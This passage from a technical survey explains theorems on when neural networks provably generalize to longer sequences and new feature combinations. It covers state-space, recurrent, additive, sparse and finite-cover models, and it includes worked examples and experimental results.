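For state-space models, with hidden state sₜ = Λsₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ and label ρ(sₜ), Theorem 5 requires the token, state and label to have the same number of coordinates, Λ and B to be invertible, and ρ to be smooth and invertible. Each label therefore determines the full hidden state, and the state has no room to store fifty earlier tokens, unlike in the counterexample for unrestricted models.

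One-token sequences give ω(B′x) = ρ(Bx) for every x. With C = B′B⁻¹, this means that ρ(z) = ω(Cz) for every state z, so the two output maps differ only by a linear change of coordinates. For two-token sequences, undoing ω gives

Λ′B′x₁ + B′x₂ = CΛBx₁ + CBx₂.

Since B′ = CB, the terms in x₂ cancel, leaving Λ′ = CΛC⁻¹. The learned state then equals C times the true state at every step, because both follow the same update in different coordinates.

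For example, suppose the state is a single number, with Λ = 0.5 and B = 2. A learner might learn B′ = 1, in which case C = 0.5 and Λ′ must be 0.5. On the sequence (1, 1, 1), the true states are 2, 3 and 3.5, and the learned states are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The learned output map doubles its input before applying ρ, so all three labels agree.

The data must satisfy two conditions. First, the first token must be able to take every value in n-dimensional space, for the same reason that Theorem 2 needs unbounded codes. If the tokens in the example never exceed 1, training on two tokens produces no state above 3, but the third state can reach 3.5, where an arbitrary invertible output map could be wrong. Second, for some length i of at least 2, the training data must include i·n sequences of that length whose stacked tokens form linearly independent vectors. For two tokens with 20 coordinates each,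 this means 40 sequences. This rank condition matters for discrete tokens. With continuous tokens, it follows from the assumption of a regular closed support, because any region with an interior contains enough independent vectors.

### Recurrent networks and permutation identification

In Theorem 6 the hidden state is sₜ = σ(Λsₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ), the label is σ(Asₜ), and A, Λ and B are square and invertible. The theorem needs training sequences of only two tokens. It concludes that the learned hidden units are the true ones in a different order, which is the most specific of the six conclusions about the representation.

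After the outer sigmoid is gone, one-token sequences give A′σ(B′x) = Aσ(Bx). Writing y for B′x, this takes the form

σ(Vy) = Uσ(y), with V = BB′⁻¹ and U = A⁻¹A′.

Each row of this equation equates σ(v·y), a sigmoid of a weighted sum, with u·σ(y), a weighted sum of sigmoids. Suppose v had two nonzero weights, v₁ and v₂. Differentiating the right side first by y₁ and then by y₂ gives zero, because each of its terms contains only one coordinate. The left side gives v₁v₂σ″(v·y), so the sigmoid would have to be straight over a whole interval, and it is not. Each row of V therefore has a single nonzero weight, and so does the matching row of U. What is left is an equation between single numbers, σ(vy) = uσ(y), which holds over an interval only if u and v are both 1. So U and V are the same permutation matrix, which only reorders coordinates. (Ahuja and Mansouri use a derivative of higher order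 when there are more than two nonzero weights, but two derivatives are enough.)

Two-token sequences then show that Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns in the new order, and by induction, every later state matches too. For example, if the true state is (0.3, 0.8), the learned state is either (0.3, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.3).

Theorem 6 makes the weakest assumption about the training data. The tokens only have to fill some region with an interior, so values between 0.4 and 0.6 would be enough, and the conclusion holds for all real tokens. Only three matrices in the class are unknown, and exact outputs on a small region determine them up to the order of the units. A real learner would not have exact outputs, and because the sigmoid is nearly straight over a narrow range, very different matrices can give almost the same predictions on the training data. Small training errors could then become large errors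 elsewhere.

### Discrete tokens

Language models work with a finite vocabulary, so their inputs have no interior and the derivatives in these proofs do not exist. Ahuja and Mansouri extend the results for one-layer output maps by comparing the labels of sequences of different lengths instead of taking derivatives. The label of each single token is enough for deep sets, but for transformers every pair of tokens must occur, including each token paired with itself.

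A deep set trained without labels at length 1 needs training sequences that repeat one token, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the model outputs the sum of g(x) over the tokens x, the true function is the sum of the tokens, and training contains only (0, 1) and (1, 0). The data then determine g(0) + g(1) = 1 but neither value separately. A model with g(0) = 0.3 and g(1) = 0.7 fits the training data perfectly but returns 1.4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. With continuous tokens, nearby training sequences would determine the slope of g and exclude this solution.

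For state-space models, the discrete theorem replaces the arbitrary output map with a one-layer map and relies on the rank condition. The recurrent case has stricter requirements. After multiplication by B, the vocabulary must contain pairs of points that differ by the same amount in one coordinate, and sets of four points that form rectangles. The last step of the proof still uses a region with an interior, which a finite vocabulary doesn't have. This gap looks easy to close, since n tokens with linearly independent vectors σ(Bx) would serve the same purpose.

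### Experiments with a known true function

Ahuja and Mansouri tested all four architectures on artificial data. They generated the labels with a randomly initialized network and trained a second network of the same architecture to predict them. Tokens had 20 coordinates, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and training sequences had up to 10 tokens. They trained each model on about 2.6 million sequences and averaged the results over five runs.

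On sequences of up to 100 tokens, the squared error stayed between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷ for every architecture. The largest of these errors corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01 on outputs that lie between 0 and 1. The test for linear identification was a linear regression between the learned and true representations, scored by R², the share of variance that the regression explains.

For composition, each coordinate's ten values in a training sequence had to add up to between 4.5 and 5.5. The test sequences came from the corners that this rule excludes, such as those in which all ten values are above 0.55.

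| Model | R² at length 20 | R² at length 100 | Loss on new combinations | R² on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep set | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 |
| Transformer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.06 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |
| State-space model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 5.92 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 |

The losses at long lengths are weaker evidence than they look. A deep set's sum grows with length, so by 100 tokens most sigmoids in the true output map should be close to 0 or 1, and the label hardly depends on the tokens. A transformer's average also varies less between sequences as they get longer. The R² values are more informative because they compare the representations directly. However, a deep set's code for a token doesn't depend on length, so its equal scores at 20 and 100 tokens are expected. The recurrent network's state stays between 0 and 1 at every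 length, so growing sums don't affect its results.

The experiments also go beyond what the theorems prove. The output maps in the main tests had two hidden layers, while Theorems 1, 3 and 6 allow only one. The tokens were bounded, which violates a condition of Theorem 5, and so were the codes, which violates a condition of Theorems 2 and 4. The models generalized anyway. Either the conditions are stricter than necessary or training favours solutions that generalize, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

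With discrete tokens, each coordinate took one of five values. The losses remained small but grew clearly with length.

| Model | Loss at length 10 | Loss at length 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep set | 3.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Transformer | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 48.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| State-space model | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.06 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Recurrent network | 0.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The transformer's loss is 28 times higher at length 90 than at length 10. An exact minimizer would have no error at either length, so this growth comes from small training errors that get larger on longer sequences. The theorems do not address this effect. Ahuja and Mansouri did not test composition with discrete tokens, because they found no practical way to sample suitable training and test sets except for very short sequences.

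In all of these tests, the labels came from the same architecture as the learner, so realizability held by construction. The results support the theorems under their own assumptions, but they provide little evidence about tasks where nobody knows whether the true function has the form of a one-block transformer.

### Softmax attention and deeper models

Transformers with softmax attention also generalized in these experiments. Ahuja and Mansouri show examples in which such a model was trained on sequences of up to 10 tokens and its predictions follow the true labels up to length 100. Their proofs do not explain this. Under softmax, changing one token changes the attention weights of all the others, so differentiating with respect to one token no longer isolates its contribution. A second block causes a similar difficulty even without softmax, because its input vectors already mix several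 tokens.

For deeper models, Ahuja and Mansouri's own guarantee replaces these restrictions on form with a bounded cover. They conjecture that the same approach can handle softmax, and cite a 2024 framework by Xinting Huang and colleagues as progress toward this. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) builds on this framework. Its idealized learner is given the true function on inputs up to half the maximum length. Among the transformers that fit exactly, it picks one that minimizes a penalty on, for example, attention between distant positions. Under the paper's conditions, the chosen transformer is also correct up to the full length once the training sequences are long enough. The vocabulary can also grow, so the guarantee extends to tokens absent from training.

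Huang, Wen and colleagues, in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, study transformers trained by gradient descent on state-tracking tasks, such as following which cup hides a ball through a series of swaps. The models write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought), and they prove that the algebraic structure of the task governs how far the learned reasoning extends to longer problems. Both results depend on how the learner chooses among the functions that fit. Unlike Theorems 1 to 6, neither implies that every function in the class that fits short sequences is correct on long ones.

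The latest version of Ahuja and Mansouri's paper also uses chain-of-thought supervision and shows that it gives length generalization for higher-capacity versions of the four architectures. This fits the pattern of Theorems 5 and 6, where each label reveals the whole hidden state, so the model computes little that the labels don't show.

*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) stays closer to the one-block case. It proves a length-generalization theorem for linear self-attention, assuming that one parameter setting fits the task at every length. It also gives the exact condition under which two settings compute the same function. As with linear identification, the settings that generalize are not unique, but a suitable transformation maps them all to the same matrix.

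*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a necessary and sufficient condition that applies to neural networks in general. The network's structure must match the task's, and its internal representations must be unambiguous and contain no more than the task needs. This condition does not require invertible activations or regular closed supports, but it covers only new combinations. It also concerns the representations a network ends up with, whereas Ahuja and Mansouri derive those representations from the architecture and the training data.

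## Structural restrictions on fixed-size inputs: additive and sparse functions

Restricting a function's form also gives guarantees for fixed-size inputs, where the test consists of new combinations of feature values rather than longer sequences. For example, suppose a function has two features, each 0 or 1, and the training data includes three of the four cases.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
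| x₁ = 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁ = 1 | 5 | ? |

If f is additive, meaning f(x₁, x₂) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), then changing x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 3 whatever x₂ is, so f(1, 1) must be 6. If the class also allows an interaction term c·x₁x₂, this term is zero in the three observed cells and adds c to the fourth, so f(1, 1) can take any value.

Even when f is additive, some sets of three or fewer cells do not determine its values on the remaining cells. Suppose training shows only the two opposite cells, f(0, 0) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 6. Both values of each feature occur in training, but additivity determines only the sum of the other two cells, f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = 8. The values 5 and 3 fit, and so do 100 and −92.

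We can represent a larger table as a graph with a point for each row and each column, and a line between a row and a column if training includes the cell where they meet. The training cells determine an additive function on the whole table exactly when this graph is connected. The value of a missing cell is found by alternately adding and subtracting the cells along a path from its row to its column, starting with addition. If training includes red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, the value for a red triangle is red circle − blue circle + blue triangle. For a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, training needs to include only 199 of the 10,000 cells, as long as they connect all the rows and columns.

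### Additive models with approximate fits

This calculation uses exact values, while a trained model has small errors that could grow in the missing cells. Dong and Ma (2022) bound this growth in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*. For any two functions in the class, they divide the average squared difference on test inputs by the same average on training inputs. Let τ be the largest value of this ratio over all pairs. If the class contains the true function, a model's squared test error is at most τ times its squared training error.

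For two discrete features, they prove that

τ ≤ (2/λ₂) · max Q(xᵢ = v)/P(xᵢ = v),

where P is the training distribution, Q is the test distribution, and the maximum runs over all values v of both features. So every feature value in the test must also occur in training, but combinations need not. The number λ₂ measures how well the training cells connect the table. It equals 1 minus the second-largest singular value of the matrix with entries P(i, j)/√(P(i)P(j)). If the graph splits into separate pieces, λ₂ is zero and the bound is infinite.

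In the two-by-two table, suppose the three observed cells are equally likely in training and all four are equally likely in the test. The singular values are 1 and ½, so λ₂ is ½. Each feature takes the value 1 with probability ⅓ in training and ½ in the test, so the maximum ratio of test to training probability is 1.5 and the bound on τ is 6. The exact value is 3, which is reached by a model that is 0.1 too low at (0, 0) and 0.1 too high at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Those errors make it 0.3 too high at (1, 1), so the mean squared error rises from 0.01 in training to 0.03 in the test.

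Dong and Ma prove a similar result for d real-valued features. They assume that each feature has the same distribution in training and test, and that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian. Then τ is at most d/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the training correlation matrix. Linear models need almost the same condition, although additive models can apply any nonlinear function to each feature. For two features with correlation c, the bound is 2/(1 − |c|), which is 4 at a correlation of 0.5 and 200 at 0.99.

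Two Gaussian features can take any pair of values unless they are perfectly correlated, so the training support is already the whole plane. The theorem is still useful because some pairs may be extremely rare in training. Dong and Ma give the example of predicting lightning storms from temperature and precipitation. The west and east coasts of the United States have a similar range of temperatures, but rain falls mainly in the cold months in the west and much less so in the east. An unrestricted model trained in the west could have a tiny training error there and a huge error on warm, rainy days in the east.

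A further theorem allows features to interact within groups. The model has the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now vectors. The two vectors must be jointly Gaussian, and each vector as a whole must have the same distribution in training and test. Without an additive form, even small networks have no guarantee. Dong and Ma show that, under a mild condition, when the test support extends beyond the training support, some two-layer networks agree perfectly in training but differ greatly in the test.

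*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) also studies sums f(x) + g(y), but measures shifts with density ratios. If the class for f is smaller than the class for g, the test error is less sensitive to a shift in the joint distribution of x and y than to a shift in the distribution of y alone.

### Known composition functions

Many outputs are not sums of their parts. In a picture of two overlapping shapes, for example, the front shape hides part of the back one. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, cover such cases with functions of the form

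f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

In the main example, each zₖ lists the position, shape, size and colour of one sprite, a simple figure on a black background. The component function φₖ draws the sprite, and the composition function C places one drawing over the other. The learner is given C but has to learn the component functions, which can be any differentiable ones. Under the theorem's conditions, a model that fits the training distribution exactly is also correct on new combinations of component values, as long as each value occurs in training.

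The main condition is that the training data must show the full effect of every component value. Formally, for each value of zₖ there must be a finite set of training examples with that value for which the derivatives of C with respect to φₖ add up to a matrix of full rank. For instance, if C multiplies two numbers, its derivative with respect to the first is the second, so an example in which the second is zero gives no information about the first. For sprites, every pixel of the back sprite must be visible in at least one training image.

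The proof uses the chain rule to write the output's derivative with respect to zₖ as the derivative of C times the derivative of φₖ. Full rank allows solving for the derivative of φₖ. Integrating it from a training point where the learned and true component functions agree then gives φₖ itself. The theorem assumes such a point exists, although the experiments worked without any knowledge of one.

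Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 images of two sprites. They compared a compositional model, which had a separate network for each sprite and a fixed composition function, with a single network of similar size. The table gives each model's R² over all combinations of sprites.

| Training images | Model | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single network | 0.931 |
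| Random combinations | Compositional | 0.957 |
| One sprite always at a base setting | Single network | −0.500 |
| One sprite always at a base setting | Compositional | 0.951 |
| Base setting, some positions missing | Compositional | 0.895 |
| Two similar sprites, wide range | Compositional | 0.945 |
| Two similar sprites, narrow range | Compositional | 0.589 |

When training kept one sprite at a base setting, the single network fitted the training distribution well (R² of 0.948) but did worse than a constant prediction when tested on all combinations. The compositional model failed when the theorem's conditions were not met. When some positions were missing from training, its errors were concentrated at those positions. It also failed with a narrow range of similar sprites, which left part of the back sprite always hidden.

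The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In another test, the sprites had a transparency channel, which makes the rank condition impossible to meet, and the model still reached an R² of 0.979. It can also be hard to show that the process generating the images satisfies the rank condition. For this reason, *CoInD* (2025) relates its method to this theorem but offers no guarantee. The method trains diffusion models, a type of image generator, to combine attributes by making them conditionally independent.

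### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, give the learner only images, whereas Wiedemer and colleagues give it the true description of both sprites in every image. The learner trains an encoder, which turns each image into a short vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into the image. The decoder is additive, meaning that it splits z into blocks, produces an image from each block and adds these images together. For two balls on a plain background, each block could hold the position of one ball.

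Lachapelle and colleagues prove that the learner cannot choose a description that mixes the two balls if reconstruction is exact and certain conditions hold. Each learned block is then an invertible function of exactly one true block. The learned decoder also matches the true one on the Cartesian-product extension of the training support, which contains every possible combination of the individual block values seen in training.

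The true decoder must be additive, smooth, invertible and sufficiently nonlinear. If it were linear, with f(z) = Az, a learner could use the decoder AV for any invertible matrix V. This decoder is still additive, and it reconstructs every image from the mixed coordinates V⁻¹z. The formal condition requires the first and second derivatives of the block decoders to be linearly independent. For two blocks with one coordinate each, this requires at least four output values, far fewer than the number of pixels in an image.

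The training support must also be path-connected, meaning that a continuous path within it joins any two of its points. If it had separate regions, the first learned block could track one ball in one region and the other ball in another. The learner could also add a constant to one component and subtract it from the other in only one region, which is the same error as with the two opposite table cells.

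In one experiment by Lachapelle and colleagues, the two balls moved only up and down, and no training image showed both in the upper half. The training heights filled an L-shaped region, whose Cartesian-product extension is the full square. The researchers scored how well the learned coordinates matched the true heights, with 100 as a perfect score. On images with both balls in the upper half, the additive decoder scored 89.5 and a non-additive one 73.7, averaged over ten runs. Only the additive decoder could generate such images.

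An additive decoder cannot represent one ball hiding another. When the balls moved in two dimensions, Lachapelle and colleagues removed all images in which the balls overlapped. But the Cartesian-product extension still includes overlapping positions, where the true image is not a sum, so the guarantee doesn't hold there. The researchers also note that separating the balls correctly on the training support is not enough for extrapolation, because an unrestricted decoder could still produce any image outside that support.

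### Allowing some interaction

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow objects to affect one another in simple ways, such as when one object reflects another. Their principle is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. Two groups of variables have at most nth-order interaction if every derivative of order n + 1 that involves both groups is zero. The function is then an additive part plus a polynomial of degree at most n in variables from different groups. It is additive for n = 1, while n = 2 also allows products of two variables from different groups.

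Extrapolation is still possible with a limited interaction, as an extension of the two-by-two table shows. Suppose f is additive apart from a term c·x₁x₂, and the training data now also include f(1, 1) = 10. Without the interaction this value would be 6, so c is 4. If x₁ can also be 2 and the training data include f(2, 0) = 9, then f(2, 1) must be 9 + 1 + 8 = 18, because raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 1 at x₁ = 0 and the interaction adds another 8 at x₁ = 2. With continuous variables, c can be computed from the derivatives of f in any small region of the training support.

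Brady and colleagues prove their results for n up to 2. If a model separates the concepts correctly on the training support, and both the model and the true function have at most nth-order interactions everywhere, then the model is correct on the whole Cartesian-product extension. They also give conditions under which the model separates the concepts. Their experiments test only the separation. They penalize a transformer decoder when a pixel attends to more than one group of variables, which limits interactions on the training images. The theorem on new combinations also requires the limit to hold outside the training support, and they leave enforcing it there to future work.

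*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) studies how to predict an image's attributes, such as the animal and the background, when some combinations are missing from training. It assumes that each attribute contributes a separate term to an energy function, which gives the log-probability of an image up to sign and a constant. The image itself doesn't have to be a sum. The method can handle a missing combination if it is an affine combination of observed ones, meaning a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1. For two attributes, the proof gets these weights by following a path through observed combinations and assigning +1 and −1 in turn, as in the table of coloured shapes. The method can't handle an attribute value that never occurs in training.

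*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) handles interactions with a model that adds noise to the arguments of nonlinear functions instead of to their outputs. The noise pushes these arguments beyond the range the training inputs alone would cover, so a learner that fits the whole distribution of outputs, not just their average, can learn each function over a wider range. The interaction part also needs a monotonicity assumption.

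### Sparse functions

Sparsity limits how many features a function uses and leaves open how it combines them. A function is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features. Aaronson and colleagues prove a sample bound for this class that holds even when the test distribution is completely different on the other features. Let d be the VC dimension of the functions allowed on any k chosen features. Leaving out a constant and a factor of log(1/(δε)), the required number of examples is

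(d + k log n)/ε.

With this many examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse hypothesis h that fits the sample has error at most ε on every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by h or by the true function f.

The proof uses the fact that whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, of which there are at most 2k. If these features have the same joint distribution in training and test, the probability of disagreement is also the same, so the classical bound on it in training also holds in test. The term k log n accounts for having to find the relevant features among all n. With k = 3 and 10,000 features, it is 3 · ln 10,000, or about 28, and with 100 million features it is only about 55.

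This result can hold even when the discrepancy between the two distributions is large. In the example of cat and dog photographs, changing the colour of the top-left pixel does not affect a function that ignores that pixel. But the theorem requires the relevant features to have the same joint distribution under both distributions, whereas additive models can handle new combinations of these features. Both features matter in the two-by-two table, so sparsity gives no guarantee for the fourth cell.

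The photographs also show why the theorem must consider the features of h as well as those of f. Suppose the animal is a single feature x₁, so that f(x) = x₁, and let x₂ be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The rule that swaps the labels when the pixel is not red is the hypothesis x₁ XOR x₂. If x₂ is always 1 in the test, this hypothesis is always wrong, even if the distribution of x₁ has not changed. Both f and this hypothesis are 2-sparse, but the theorem's guarantee still holds only for f when x₂ changes in this way. So the test distributions covered by the guarantee depend on which fitting function is chosen, whereas Ahuja and Mansouri's theorems cover the same test distributions for every function that fits.

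Aaronson and colleagues model Goodman's puzzle in the same way, with two features: the time t, and e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The "green" hypothesis is f(t, e) = e. The "grue" hypothesis returns e before a certain date and 1 − e afterwards, so it uses both features. The class excludes "grue" when k = 1, but includes it if the learner needs k = 2 because the true function might depend on two features.

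Aaronson and colleagues also relax the two main assumptions. If the distributions match only approximately on the relevant features, with a weight ratio of at least r, the learner needs about 1/r times as many examples. The agnostic version drops realizability. Let opt be the lowest training error in the class, and λ the lowest combined training and test error, as in the discrepancy bound. A hypothesis that minimizes the error on the sample then has a test error of at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where the relevant features are here those used by the hypothesis or by the function that achieves λ. For example, if opt is 0.05 and λ is 0.12, the bound is 0.17 + ε when r is 1 and 0.34 + ε when r is ½. In this version, the sample size grows with 1/(r²ε²).

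### Subspace juntas and the choice of features

Goodman's point about vocabulary applies to sparsity too, because sparsity depends on the choice of features. If the second feature were "grue-like", with a value that switches at Goodman's date, the "grue" hypothesis would be the sparser one. In a more ordinary case, a function of the average brightness of 100 pixels uses 100 features, but it would use only one if the average were itself a feature.

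Aaronson and colleagues reply that the choice is not completely arbitrary, because experience always comes divided into distinguished features, such as what we see and what we hear. They also extend their theorem to subspace juntas, functions of the form g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows. Such a function depends on only k weighted sums of the features, and rotating the coordinates doesn't change k. The brightness example is a subspace junta with k = 1. The training and test distributions must now match on the subspace spanned by the rows of the true and learned matrices, but can differ arbitrarily in directions perpendicular to it.

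This extension makes the class much larger. Even if g is a single fixed function, the class can have infinite VC dimension. Aaronson and colleagues show this with a square wave that switches between 0 and 1 at every whole number, because the direction of W can encode any set of labels in its binary digits. They therefore restrict g to fixed logical combinations of t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ, which include classifiers built from networks with piecewise polynomial activations. The VC dimension is then at most

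2(kn + t·B) · log(12t(ℓ + 1)),

where B is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree ℓ in k variables. The term kn replaces k log n. With 10,000 features and k = 3, it is 30,000 instead of 28. Some growth in proportion to n is unavoidable, since linear classifiers through the origin are subspace juntas with k = 1 and have VC dimension n.

Subspace juntas resolve the objection only for linear changes of features. They cover the average brightness, but the change from "emerald" to "grue-like" involves a date and is not linear, so for Goodman's own example the argument still depends on the claim that some features are more natural than others.

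### Predicting income in another state

Aaronson and colleagues also studied the link between sparsity and generalization by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 in US census data from 2024. They trained on 80% of 81,451 people in California and tested on 58,797 people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the standard set of features for this task. They used logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and varied its strength. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, over five runs.

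| Nonzero coefficients (average) | California, held-out people | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 52 | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in California hardly changes beyond about 100 coefficients. In Texas it peaks at about 100 and then falls, until the model with 702 coefficients does worse than the one with 8. The larger models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, which fits the theory. But Aaronson and colleagues compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem concerns the joint distribution of all relevant features, and nobody knows which features the true function uses. They therefore describe the result as an association.

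In this experiment, a weaker penalty allows larger coefficients as well as more features. Between the two weakest penalties, the average number of nonzero coefficients rises only from 701 to 702, but accuracy in Texas falls from 79.0% to 77.3%. At least this last part of the decline probably comes from the larger coefficients.

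## Finite classes and classes with a bounded cover

One-block, additive and sparse models restrict the form of the functions in the class. For length generalization, Ahuja and Mansouri also prove two theorems that limit only the number of distinguishable functions. Theorem 7 covers finite classes, and Theorem 8 extends the result to infinite classes in which finitely many functions approximate all the others at every sequence length.

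### Finite classes

Any architecture defines a finite class if each parameter can take only finitely many values, as on any computer. For example, a network with 100 parameters of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸¹. The class is finite whatever the model's width or number of blocks, and this includes transformers with fixed position encodings.

By Theorem 7, if a finite class contains the true function f, there is a finite length T₀ such that every minimizer of the risk R(h; T) with T > T₀ is correct at all lengths. The proof starts from the definition of R(h; T) as a sum of errors over positions 1 to T, which cannot fall as T grows. Each function h in the class therefore either has zero risk at every T or has a first length T_h at which its risk becomes positive and then stays positive. Since f always has zero risk, h cannot be a minimizer once T reaches T_h. Because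 the class is finite, there is a largest T_h, and training at that length leaves only functions that equal f at every length, possibly with different parameters.

Suppose the class contains the true sum and four wrong versions, which add 5 to the sum when the list is longer than 10, 50, 1,000 and 1,000,000 numbers respectively. Training on lists of length 20 rules out only the first wrong version, and ruling out all four requires lists of at least 1,000,001 numbers. If the class contains a wrong version for every whole-number cutoff, there is no largest T_h and therefore no threshold.

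The theorem proves that T₀ is finite but gives no estimate of it, and the size of the class doesn't give one either. A class that contains only the true sum and the version that changes after one million numbers has a threshold of about a million, while a much larger class could have a threshold of 2. The training data can't be used to check whether T has passed T₀, because a wrong function may fit them as well as a correct one does. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) defines a stricter property, which requires a learner that can also determine what training length is enough. Even the class of all finite languages (finite sets of strings) lacks this property, because a learner that has checked every string up to length 10 cannot rule out a member of length 11.

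### One cover for all lengths

If the class is infinite, the proof needs another way to limit the lengths T_h. A finite cover can repair the proof if its members stay close to the functions they represent at every length. The sums with an offset of 5 have no such cover. Any two of them differ by 5 at some length, so no function is within 2 of both at every length, and a cover with radius 2 would need infinitely many members.

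Ahuja and Mansouri get a cover from a condition on the parameters. Let θ be the vector of all parameters. The uniform Lipschitz condition is

‖h(x₁, …, xₜ; θ) − h(x₁, …, xₜ; θ′)‖ ≤ L·‖θ − θ′‖

for every length t, every sequence and every pair of parameter settings, with the same constant L throughout. If the parameters are bounded, finitely many settings cover them with radius ε/L. Every function in the class then has a member of the cover within ε of it, on all sequences of all lengths. In the earlier example of a model with one parameter, multiplying the average of the tokens by θ satisfies the condition, while multiplying their sum does not.

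The step from parameters to functions doesn't need Lipschitz continuity. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a more general version that only requires the output change to shrink to zero along with the parameter change. For example, if a parameter change of r changes the output by at most √r, covering the parameters at radius ε² is enough to cover the functions at radius ε.

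### Theorem 8 and its constrained learner

The learner in Theorem 8 searches only the cover and accepts any member whose expected error is at most ε at each length from 1 to T. The theorem states that, under realizability and the uniform Lipschitz condition, there is a finite T₀ such that, for T > T₀, every accepted function has an error of at most ε at all lengths.

The learner always has a function to accept, because the cover contains a member that passes the test at every length. The true function has some parameter setting θ*, and the cover contains a setting within ε/L of θ*. The outputs under these two settings differ by at most ε on every sequence, so the squared error is at most ε², which is less than ε if ε is below 1.

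As T grows, each additional length adds a requirement, so the set of accepted functions can lose members but never gain any. A finite set can shrink only finitely many times, so from some length T₀ onwards it stays the same. Every function that remains has error at most ε at every length, because training at a length where its error exceeded ε would remove it.

The learner needs a separate limit on the error at each length because the cover may not contain f. The lowest total risk may then be above zero, and the function that achieves it can have a large error at one length. Suppose function A has an error of 0.09 at each of ten lengths, while function B has no error at the first nine and an error of 0.8 at the tenth. B has the lower total, 0.8 against 0.9, but with ε = 0.1 the constrained learner accepts only A.

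Ahuja and Mansouri compare this with collaborative learning, in which the learner must find one model that works for several players with different data distributions. Each sequence length in their theorem corresponds to a player. The constrained learner also resembles group-distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the largest error over a set of groups. If the groups are the training lengths, group DRO on the cover returns a function that the constrained learner would accept, because at least one member of the cover has an error of at most ε in every group. Theorem 8 adds a guarantee for lengths not seen in training.

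The guarantee has to allow a small error. Suppose each function in a class equals f plus an offset of max(0, θ − 1/t) at length t, where θ is between 0 and 1 and the true value of θ is 0. This class satisfies the condition with L = 1. After training at length 10, the function with θ = 0.1 fits perfectly, but its offset is 0.05 at length 20 and 0.09 at length 100. For any training length T, the function with θ = 1/T fails in the same way, so the class has no threshold for exact generalization. However, the offset of a function that fits up to length T never exceeds 1/T, so the possible error shrinks as T grows.

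Ahuja and Mansouri state Theorem 8 only for learners that search the cover, but a similar argument works for a learner that searches the whole class and reaches exactly zero training risk. The learned h agrees with f up to length T, so the member of the cover nearest to h is within ε of f at these lengths. If T is large enough, this member stays within ε of f at all lengths, measured by root-mean-square error. Since h is within ε of this member, it is within 2ε of f.

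### The size of the cover

If θ has d coordinates and its norm is at most c, a cover with radius η needs at most (2c√d/η)^d settings, by a standard bound in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. It needs at least (c/η)^d, because a ball of radius η fills only a fraction (η/c)^d of the parameter space. The table uses 100 parameters, c = 1 and ε = 0.1.

| Lipschitz constant L | Radius η = ε/L | Settings needed, at most | Settings needed, at least |
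|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 2,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³³⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 200,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁵³⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ |

A learner could not check these settings one by one in any practical amount of time, even though a network with 100 parameters is very small. A recurrent network with three 20 by 20 matrices has 1,200 parameters, and the upper bound for L = 10 is then about 10⁴⁶⁰⁹. Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that their constrained learner is computationally intractable. They suggest that methods related to group DRO might be a practical substitute and might generalize to longer sequences better than ordinary risk minimization, but they don't test this.

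### How depth enters

Theorem 8 allows any fixed number of blocks, but each additional block can increase L. In a single transformer block, the output depends on the parameters of ω directly and on the parameters of ψ through the input to ω. Suppose ω changes by at most L_ω per unit change in its parameters and by at most M per unit change in its input, and ψ changes by at most L_ψ per unit change in its parameters. The output of the block then changes by at most

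L_ω·‖θ_ω − θ′_ω‖ + M·L_ψ·‖θ_ψ − θ′_ψ‖.

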